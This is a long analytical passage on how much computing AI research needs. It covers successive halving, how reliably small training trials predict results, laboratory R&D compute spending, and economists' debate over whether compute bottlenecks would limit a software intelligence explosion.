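### Stopping poor runs early

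Stopping poor runs before they finish also saves computation. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) analyses a method for doing this called successive halving. Researchers divide the computing budget equally between several rounds. In the first round, they train every design briefly, then drop the worse half. In the next round, they train only the remaining designs, so each gets twice as much additional training as before. They repeat this until one design remains.

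With 1,024 designs there are ten rounds. If the winner gets one full run of training in total, the whole search takes about as much computing as ten full runs, instead of 1,024. Researchers who don't know how large a computing budget they need can start with a small one and keep doubling it, which uses at most twice as much computing as they would have used had they known.

The ladder starts a new, larger network on each rung, whereas successive halving continues training the same networks. Successive halving therefore avoids repeating work, but it favours designs that learn quickly at first. Similarly, ranking newborn mammals by ability after one day would put a foal, which can already walk, above a human baby. The method finds the best design only if early results distinguish it from the others before it would be dropped.

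### Recent tests of small trials

Picking the best design from small trials is a different task from predicting a loss, and for years researchers had little direct evidence of how well small trials did it. They would choose a design or dataset from small runs and train one large model, so nobody saw how the rejected options would have done at that scale. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained the rejected options too. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on each of 25 collections of text. They trained each combination three times, for 1,050 models in all.

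Magnusson and colleagues then tested how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for a billion-parameter model. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters, which needed about 1/44 of the computation, were right about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several sizes, and none gave better choices for the same computation than ranking the collections at one size.

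An error rate of 20% compounds over a ladder with four cuts. If the best design had an 80% chance of surviving each cut, it would reach the full run only 41% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the best design probably stands out more than the typical winner of a pair. Losing it to a design almost as good would also matter little. Even so, researchers should probably take several designs to full length rather than trust the cut from ten to one.

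Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, think that small trials have a bad reputation because researchers don't tune them enough. They fitted scaling laws to Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 16 it was too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

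Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A team that tunes well at small scale should therefore need little tuning for the full run. But if each of the 10,000 designs needs 256 trials on the bottom rung of the ladder instead of one, that rung takes as much compute as 25.6 full runs instead of 0.1. Researchers could reduce this by making those trials smaller still, or by accepting a cruder ranking in the first round.

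Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on an old dispute about where in a Transformer to put normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a reasonable range. Putting it before each layer's main calculation ("pre-norm") is now considered the right choice, but the field took nearly three years to settle on it. The researchers trained 1,535 models of three sizes, using as much computation in total as four to five training runs of a billion-parameter model. Training a model a hundred times larger takes about 10,000 times as much computation, so the whole comparison would use about 1/2,000 of the computation needed to train that larger model.

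Pre-norm was easier to tune and did better in the range of sizes they tested. The extrapolation to larger sizes was less clear. The other design appeared to overtake pre-norm when they allowed each design its own value of c, but not when they required the same value for both. They chose pre-norm by weighing all the evidence, including how hard each design was to tune. They also knew which answer the field had reached, which nobody can know for a new design.

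Small measurement errors can greatly change an extrapolation. In the three invented runs above, changing the middle loss from 3.60 to 3.61 moves the best-fit value of c from 2 to about 1.47 and the forecast at 10^24 FLOP from 2.52 to 2.40. A further tenfold increase in computation would change the forecast by less. More runs reduce the error, but Lourie and colleagues found that c still varied widely between fits that each used 128 runs at each of four sizes.

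### When the ranking changes with size

Even a perfectly measured small trial can mislead developers about larger models, and GPT-3's design relied on a mistaken extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that as computation grows, developers should enlarge the model much faster than the training text, so GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens of text per parameter. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule now named after their model Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count and how to tune models of each size.

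Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger sizes. At the scale reached by 2023, following the Chinchilla rule cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 3.7. The error therefore made large models use several times more computation than necessary, but they still worked, which roughly fits "worked well enough the first time".

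Gundlach and colleagues looked for other improvements that depend on size. Earlier research had estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but their own experiments on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other published research, they estimated that improvements they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold, for a total of less than a hundredfold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes they tested predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold, so researchers who test each idea alone will overestimate what a combination can do.

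They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks many language researchers had used before, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended the two scaling laws to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Measured in orders of magnitude, this switch and the Chinchilla rule together made up 88% of the improvement they could explain.

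That percentage depends on an extrapolation from very small models over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference between the scaling exponents were 25% larger or smaller. But they mainly tuned learning rates, and acknowledge that more thorough tuning might narrow the gap or change the trend. This is a serious worry, given how sensitive Lourie and colleagues found small models to be.

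If they are right, small trials greatly underestimate the most important discoveries. The Transformer would still have survived the ladder's early cuts, because it was already ahead in the small runs. The ladder fails when a design starts behind but improves faster with size. Suppose a new design needs four times as much computation as its rivals on the bottom rung, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in size. It would draw level at 1/1,000 of a full run and be eight times as efficient at full size, but the researchers would have dropped it long before then.

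Researchers could reduce this risk by comparing trends instead of single results. Giving all 10,000 designs a second trial at 1/10,000 of full size would raise the ladder's total only from 1.4 to 2.3 full-run equivalents. A trend based on two small sizes is unreliable, as the normalisation example shows, but it would at least show which designs are catching up fast.

Designs whose advantages appear only at large scale may also be rarer than history suggests. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), past progress favoured large models, but this may be because researchers expected to have more computing each year and so developed methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed amount of computing, they might have found different improvements, which small trials could detect.

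### Abilities and failures that small models don't show

Small models lack some abilities altogether. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that on some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until they have been trained with a large amount of computation. A trial below that level gives every design the same score. OpenAI found an even more misleading pattern on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where performance had worsened as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend. An earlier study by Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale.

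Better measurements help with part of this problem. If a model's probability of giving the right answer rises from 1% to 3%, the probability has tripled, but the model's score barely changes because it still gets almost every answer wrong. Magnusson and colleagues used such probabilities from small models to choose between datasets for training a larger one. On several well-known benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming, they chose correctly more than 80% of the time using models trained with only 0.01% of the larger model's computation. On others, such as a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, small models were almost no use.

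Lourie and colleagues use the loss instead of benchmarks. Models trained on the same data with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, even when their architectures differ. This doesn't hold when the data change. Someone searching for human-level AI would probably want to vary what the learner experiences as well as how it learns, for example by comparing a learner that only reads with one that also controls a robot. The loss can't rank those two learners because they predict different things.

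Other problems appear only on large machines. A method for splitting a run across many chips may work on eight but fail on thousands, so testing it takes a lot of hardware for a short time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists one such method from 2021, whose developers used negligible computation in total but ran it on a machine rated at 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is 480 times the central brain rate, so a project can need a very fast machine for its experiments even when N is tiny.

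### What individual innovations cost

Barnett mainly wanted to find out how much computation researchers use to develop one improvement. He listed 36 innovations that went into the main training runs of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the computation used in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in experiments | Share of a 10^24 FLOP lifetime |
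|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic architecture | 4 × 10^19 | 1/25,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Faster way to do the same arithmetic | 6 × 10^20 | 1/1,600 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance of model size and text | 1.05 × 10^23 | 1/10 |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Divides a network into specialised parts | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1/8 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | 2/5 |

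About half of the 36 innovations used no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. The most important architecture on the list was among those that used the least, while the Chinchilla result, which corrected a mistaken extrapolation from small models, took over 2,000 times as much. Leaving out the nine innovations that needed negligible computation, Barnett found that computation use was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. But researchers with more computing power tend to run larger experiments, so this growth doesn't show that new ideas need that much.

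Barnett's whole list adds up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.5 full-run equivalents at the central estimate. Its closeness to the ladder's 1.4 is a coincidence, because Barnett counted only successful ideas and the experiments in their original papers. He left out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, the earlier research that each idea built on, and unpublished work at closed laboratories. If there were nine failures for every success, and each used as much computation as a success, the total would be 15 full-run equivalents. Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, not final training runs, now make up most of the cost of developing a model, whereas experiments account for less than a third of the ladder's computation.

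### If one full run isn't enough

The ladder's weakest assumption is that the design that wins at 1/100 of full size also works at full size. That design might fail for reasons no small trial could show, or one of the other nine might have been better. The total computing power then depends almost entirely on how many full-length runs are needed, because the lower rungs add only 0.4. The table uses an e of 1 and a 30-year education.

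| Full-length runs | Full-run equivalents (N) | Multiple for a ten-year project | Multiple for a three-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 14 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 31 | 104 |
| 100 | 100.4 | 301 | 1,004 |

The machine with 365 times the brain's computing power, which finishes a full-length run in 30 days, can complete any of the three searches within ten years. It can complete the first two within three years, but the search with 100 full runs would need a faster machine to finish in that time.

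Only ten designs are left at 1/100 of full size, so 100 full runs would mean about ten attempts at each. The researchers could instead test a hundred times as many designs at every rung, so that 100 different designs reach full length. They would then start with a million designs, as many as in the 2015 projection, but use the equivalent of 140 full runs instead of the projection's 300,000. To push N into the thousands, they would have to take thousands of designs to full length, which would make sense only if the trials at 1/100 were very little help in predicting which designs would work.

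## What laboratories spend on experiments

The ladder of trials uses most of its computing for the full-length run, but AI companies divide theirs very differently. In 2024, the final training runs for OpenAI's released models accounted for only about a tenth of its spending on computing for research and development. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models it never released.

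Epoch AI estimated this from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later described. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its bills for rented computing cover nearly everything it used. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users). They also list $1 billion for research computing, "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI charged only part of the cost to 2024. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread the cost over two years, which would make the full cost $2 billion. Training and research would then total $5 billion, and inference would bring the total to nearly $7 billion.

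The largest final run was for the language model GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values from the middle of each range give about $390 million. For the other models, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the computation and converted it to dollars. Together, the final runs came to about $500 million.

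Most of these numbers are uncertain, and the investor documents included a forecast for the last three months of 2024. But the final runs' share stays small under other assumptions. If OpenAI spread the cost of its research computing over four years instead of two, R&D computing cost $7 billion and final runs took 7% of it. If the $1 billion was the whole cost of that computing, they took 12%. At the top of all three ranges for GPT-4.5, that run cost $1.2 billion, which would still leave about three quarters of the R&D computing budget for other work.

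OpenAI's accounts provide a rough check on the $5 billion figure for computing. TechSpot puts the company's total R&D expense in 2024 at $7.81 billion. If computing cost that much, about $2.8 billion was left for salaries and everything else.

### Two companies that published their accounts

The Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on R&D computing. They had also published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate what the final training runs cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two amounts. It matches each company's spending with the models released about three months later, because a company pays for most of the research before a release.

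They converted computation into money with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for most training, on a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate of a brain's lifetime total, takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million, less than a quarter of Cotra's 2019 price.

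| Company | Spending period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

MiniMax's ratio is the least certain. It depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share falls to 12.2% and the ratio rises to about 8. That ratio is too high, because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo. The period is also somewhat uncertain, since another Epoch AI page gives almost the same R&D spending, $142 million, for only nine months. Z.ai's total leaves out the cost of hardware it owned, so its true ratio may be somewhat higher.

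The cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, is also uncertain. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, and Denain and Wu give two different ranges for chip utilisation, 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Lower utilisation makes the final runs more expensive and the ratio smaller.

All three ratios are based on dollars, whereas N, the number of full-run equivalents, is based on computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or decide what to try next. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, the ratios in FLOP are about 6 for OpenAI, 3 for MiniMax and 5 for Z.ai.

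### From spending to full-run equivalents

Each of these ratios is a year's research spending divided by the cost of all that year's final runs, so it isn't a value of N. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion by the cost of GPT-4.5 alone gives about 13. The $5 billion also includes work that wasn't a trial of any design, such as generating training data.

The ratios also leave out most of the search that made these models possible. Each company started with the Transformer and decades of published research, and learned from rivals' successes and failures without paying for their experiments.

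In FLOP, the earlier work adds surprisingly little, because computing has grown so fast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If research computing had always grown at that pace, all the earlier years together would add only a third to the latest year's total. Rivals add more. The five leading American laboratories together had about 3.5 times as much computing as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Applying both corrections to OpenAI's ratio gives

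10.4 × 4/3 × 3.5 = 49

So even if one laboratory's models depended on everything all five had ever tried, the search behind them would total about 50 full-run equivalents. This estimate is crude. It leaves out universities and Chinese companies, but it also counts much duplicated work. The error would have to be very large for the true figure to be in the thousands.

The more serious problem is that these companies were looking for better versions of a design they already had. If human-level AI needs a very different design, the amount spent on improving Transformers reveals little about how much it would take to find that design. Spending on experiments also depends on what a company can afford and expects to gain, so it may be far more or far less than the search required.

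Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies save money by following the leaders. A follower can skip many failed experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its R&D computing. MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. If followers do save on experiments, their low ratios would measure the computing needed to copy a discovery, which can be much less than the computing needed to make it.

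A discovery can also raise the ratio by making final runs cheaper. This probably happened at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text, let OpenAI reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of that earlier training. But scaling up these methods took many experiments. GPT-5's final run was therefore probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on R&D computing rose to about $8 billion in 2025. If OpenAI spent as much on final runs that year as in 2024, the ratio rose from 10 to about 17.

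### Fleets measured in brains

The weak and strong claims concern computing speed as well as N. Epoch AI estimates, in H100-equivalents, how much computing power the five leading American laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. Numbers stored in 8 bits are less precise than the 16-bit numbers common in training, but an H100 can process them twice as fast.

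Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's peak 8-bit speed as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The number of brains that a laboratory's fleet of chips can match is therefore

H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10^15 / b

For OpenAI's 1,743,000 H100-equivalents and a brain rate of 10^15, this gives the equivalent of 3.45 million brains. The table shows the same calculation for the other laboratories at the end of 2025.

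| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | Brains at b = 10^13 | Brains at b = 10^15 | Brains at b = 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 345 million | 3.45 million | 34,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 313 million | 3.13 million | 31,300 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 236 million | 2.36 million | 23,600 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 197 million | 1.97 million | 19,700 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 122 million | 1.22 million | 12,200 |

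These are peak speeds, which no laboratory achieves. A chip training with 16-bit numbers at 25% utilisation runs at about 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, an eighth of its 8-bit peak. At that speed, and using the central estimate of the brain's computing rate, OpenAI's fleet matches about 430,000 brains, DeepMind's 390,000, Anthropic's 290,000, Meta's 250,000 and SpaceXAI's 150,000.

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported. The company disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimated which chips would use that much power. A separate estimate from OpenAI's spending gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The figure for Anthropic relies on a leaked OpenAI memo about its rival's capacity. The figures for DeepMind and Meta rely on guesses about how much of the parent company's computing each laboratory receives. DeepMind's range is the widest,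 from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. An error of two or three times would still change the count much less than the brain rate does, which changes it by a factor of 10,000 across the table.

The 2015 essay predicted that a company able to pay for the million lifetimes would own enough hardware to run one or two million learners at once. OpenAI had passed that point by the end of 2025, assuming peak hardware speed and the central estimate of the brain's computing rate. At realistic utilisation, it had about a fifth of the computing power needed for two million learners.

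### Lifetimes per year

About half of OpenAI's computing went to R&D in 2025. Its fleet grew from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100-equivalents over the year, so with steady growth it averaged about 900,000, of which R&D had 450,000. A year has 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. At peak speed, the annual total for R&D was

450,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 3.16 × 10^7 = 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP

At realistic utilisation it was an eighth of that, or 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Dividing this by the lifetime total gives the number of times OpenAI's researchers could have run as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime.

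| Brain rate (b) | Lifetime total | Lifetimes in 2025 at peak speed | Lifetimes in 2025 at realistic utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 2.8 million | 350,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 28,000 | 3,500 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 280 | 35 |

Calculating from spending gives almost the same answer, since $8 billion buys about 3,600 lifetimes at $2.2 million each. Both methods assume 25% utilisation, so their agreement supports only the estimate of how many chip-hours OpenAI used.

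By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D. At realistic utilisation and the central estimate of the brain's computing rate, that matches about 220,000 brains working at once, or 7,000 lifetimes a year. Under the weak claim, researchers need the computing power of 365 brains, which fits a thirty-year education into a month. OpenAI had 600 times that much. Even if the brain's rate is 10^17 FLOP per second, OpenAI had six times as much as it needed.

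Much smaller companies could also meet the weak claim. MiniMax's $141 million, less than 3% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget, would buy about 63 lifetimes. Over a year, that is the work of about 2,000 brains. MiniMax could therefore finish a full-length run in under a week if the run could be spread over its chips.

If an artificial learner needs 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, which is Cotra's inefficiency factor, one full education takes 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025 would have covered only three or four educations of that size. The research chips it had at the end of that year would have needed about seven weeks for each one. MiniMax's R&D budget would have paid for about a sixteenth of one.

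OpenAI could also meet the lower end of the strong claim. If e is 1, a thousand full-length trials take 10^27 FLOP, which the research chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have completed in less than two months. A million such trials would have taken the same chips more than 140 years. But if the fleet kept quadrupling every year and R&D kept its share of it, OpenAI would complete a million by late 2029.

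That growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share of the world's AI chips. Once they have most of the supply, they can't keep growing faster than the industry. Quadrupling every year would then require annual investment in chips and data centres, already near $1 trillion, to more than double each year. According to the article, this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

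OpenAI used its computing power for many small experiments and a few much larger final runs, not for thousands of brain-sized trials. Each final run used far more computation than the central estimate for a brain's lifetime. But by 2025, a laboratory would have had enough computing power to run a thousand full-length trials, unless the brain rate or the inefficiency factor is near the top of its range.

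### Spending in 2026

Later figures are higher still. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion. If training, research and internal use kept the same share, and chip prices had risen by about 30%, as Epoch AI reported in May, spending at that rate would buy around 9,000 lifetimes a year.

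Neither company has published how much of its 2026 R&D computing goes to final runs, so the ratios for 2024 and 2025 may no longer hold. A growing share of R&D computing goes to AI programs that write code and help with research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. These agents may help find a better design, but running them doesn't test one. Estimating N from laboratories' spending will become harder unless they publish how they divide their computing, as Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

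## Whether computing or researchers limit the search

The number of full-run equivalents, N, depends on who is searching as well as on the problem, though the formula for M treats it as a fact about the problem alone. A good researcher can rule out a bad design by thinking about it, without the week of computing a careless one would use. If thought can replace trials, a laboratory with more or better researchers needs less computing to make the same discovery. Otherwise, the extra researchers will mostly wait for chips to run their trials.

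### Trading researchers for trials

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Here the output is the pace of research, F, and the inputs are experiment compute, K, and research labour, L. A common choice is the constant-elasticity form:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much computing matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ% more computing per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a shortage of either with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage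 of one limits how much a laboratory can gain by adding more of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

Take equal weights, start with both inputs at 1, and multiply labour by ten while computing stays fixed. With σ at 2, the pace becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 × √10)^2 = 4.3

With σ at 0.5, it becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) = 1.8

The gap widens as labour grows.

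| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

The formula also shows how much computing extra researchers could save. Suppose a search needs 3,000 times the brain rate, and the laboratory multiplies its research staff by ten while keeping the same pace of progress. With σ at 0.5, the search still needs about 1,600 times the brain rate, and no number of researchers could reduce that below 1,500. With σ at 1, it needs 300. With σ at 2, just four times the staff could keep up the pace with no experiments at all, which is hard to believe in a field as empirical as machine learning. The formula is plausible only fairly close to the mix of researchers and chips that laboratories have today.

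### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what AI companies bought as prices changed. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and ended up with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the formula implies

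ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. σ is the slope of the line relating computing per employee to the price of labour relative to computing. Over the period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The slope was 2.58, which means that people and computing are strong substitutes.

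But a laboratory may care less about how much computing it has than about how many experiments it can run near the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second version of their model, which replaces research computing with research computing divided by training computing. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

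The same purchases can support both answers because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of computing halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it. An experiment at a tenth of full size then costs five times as much as before. A company that now spends a larger share of its budget on experiments has bought more computing as its price fell, which is how companies treat substitutes. It has also kept paying for large experiments as their price rose, which is how companies treat complements.

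Which version is right depends on how small a useful trial can be. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a factor for this, equal to 1,000 if researchers can extrapolate reliably from trials at a thousandth of full size. A constant factor doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But if researchers keep learning to work with smaller trials, the factor rises, and a laboratory can run more useful experiments on the same chips.

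The data are too weak to choose between the two values. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers and prices. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts also include people who do no research, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites.

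Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every variation they tried, but the first estimate varies more than that suggests. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they leave out the years before 2020. It falls to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently, which would make computing and researchers complements rather than substitutes. They also point out that if the first version were right, adding training computing to the equation shouldn't change the answer, but it changed it completely. That is evidence against the first version, but it gives little support to the second.

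### A ceiling on the pace of research

Whitfill and Wu wanted to settle an argument about what happens when AI systems can do AI research. Better algorithms would let a laboratory run more and cleverer AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. Forecasters call a runaway version of this a software intelligence explosion. The usual objection is that experiments take computing power, so past some point adding researchers doesn't help. This is the premise that discovery needs fast, plentiful trials, applied to the extreme case where labour is unlimited.

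Researchers at Epoch AI quantified the objection using an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that a value this low in AI research would stop a runaway after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, disputed this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first calculated how fast progress could get at each elasticity if computing stayed fixed and labour grew without limit. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights on labour and computing, the maximum was about six times today's pace.

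One reply to calculations like this uses a thought experiment about a world with today's computing and only one researcher, who thinks a tenth as fast as an ordinary one. If he used the same formula with the same equal weights, he would conclude that unlimited help could speed up his work only sixfold. Companies with thousands of staff clearly work much more than six times as fast as he would. The weights therefore have to fit the mix of inputs at the starting point, with a larger weight for an input in short supply.

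For a company that spends its money well, each input's weight equals its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that leading laboratories spend between 59% and 75% of their research budgets on computing and the rest on salaries. The last column of the table repeats Davidson's calculation with a weight of two thirds for computing.

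| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling with equal weights | Ceiling with computing at two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |

Davidson estimates the elasticity from the ceiling. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 rather unlikely, because unlimited researchers could do so much with fixed computing. They could run smaller experiments, design each one better, stop failures early and speed up every piece of software involved. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. With equal weights, his argument implies a σ between 0.83 and 1. But he bases his view of the ceiling on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured it. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

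He has other reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. They come from factories where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times faster if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. This suggests that in an ordinary search, too, a small team of excellent people could manage with far fewer trials than a large average one.

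Davidson also argues that computing isn't really a fixed input, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. One reply is that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and efficiency gains don't increase their number, since laboratories use the same gains to build larger models. Davidson answers that the number of these large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good objection to Whitfill and Wu's second version, but it isn't decisive, because staff and total computing grew enormously over the same years and that growth could have hidden a worsening shortage.

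Josephson (2025) supports the sceptics in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reporting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and confirm. If so, a laboratory confined to small trials could keep making discoveries but miss the most valuable ones, such as those whose advantage over older designs grows with scale.

Computing can also hold research back without imposing any ceiling. Ho and Whitfill define the return to research, r, so that doubling the inputs multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. A runaway needs r above 1. They measured research effort by published papers and got central estimates above 1 in three fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives these estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 and takes them as evidence that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an explosion.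 It calls the evidence about computing mixed. But the estimates assume that all the inputs grow. If only labour grows, with σ equal to 1 and a weight of two thirds on computing, the effective return is a third of r, or 0.4 to 0.6. Ho and Whitfill point out that this puts all their estimates below 1.

In April 2025 Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective training computing by a factor of at least 100,000 within a year. A laboratory can plan a search without settling that question, because none is about to have unlimited researchers. If σ is 0.83, the bottom of his range, and computing has a weight of two thirds, ten times as many researchers make progress 1.9 times as fast, and ten times as much computing makes it 4.1 times as fast. On those assumptions, the premise is roughly right that computing matters more, but it wrongly leaves out researchers.

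### What algorithmic progress can't tell us

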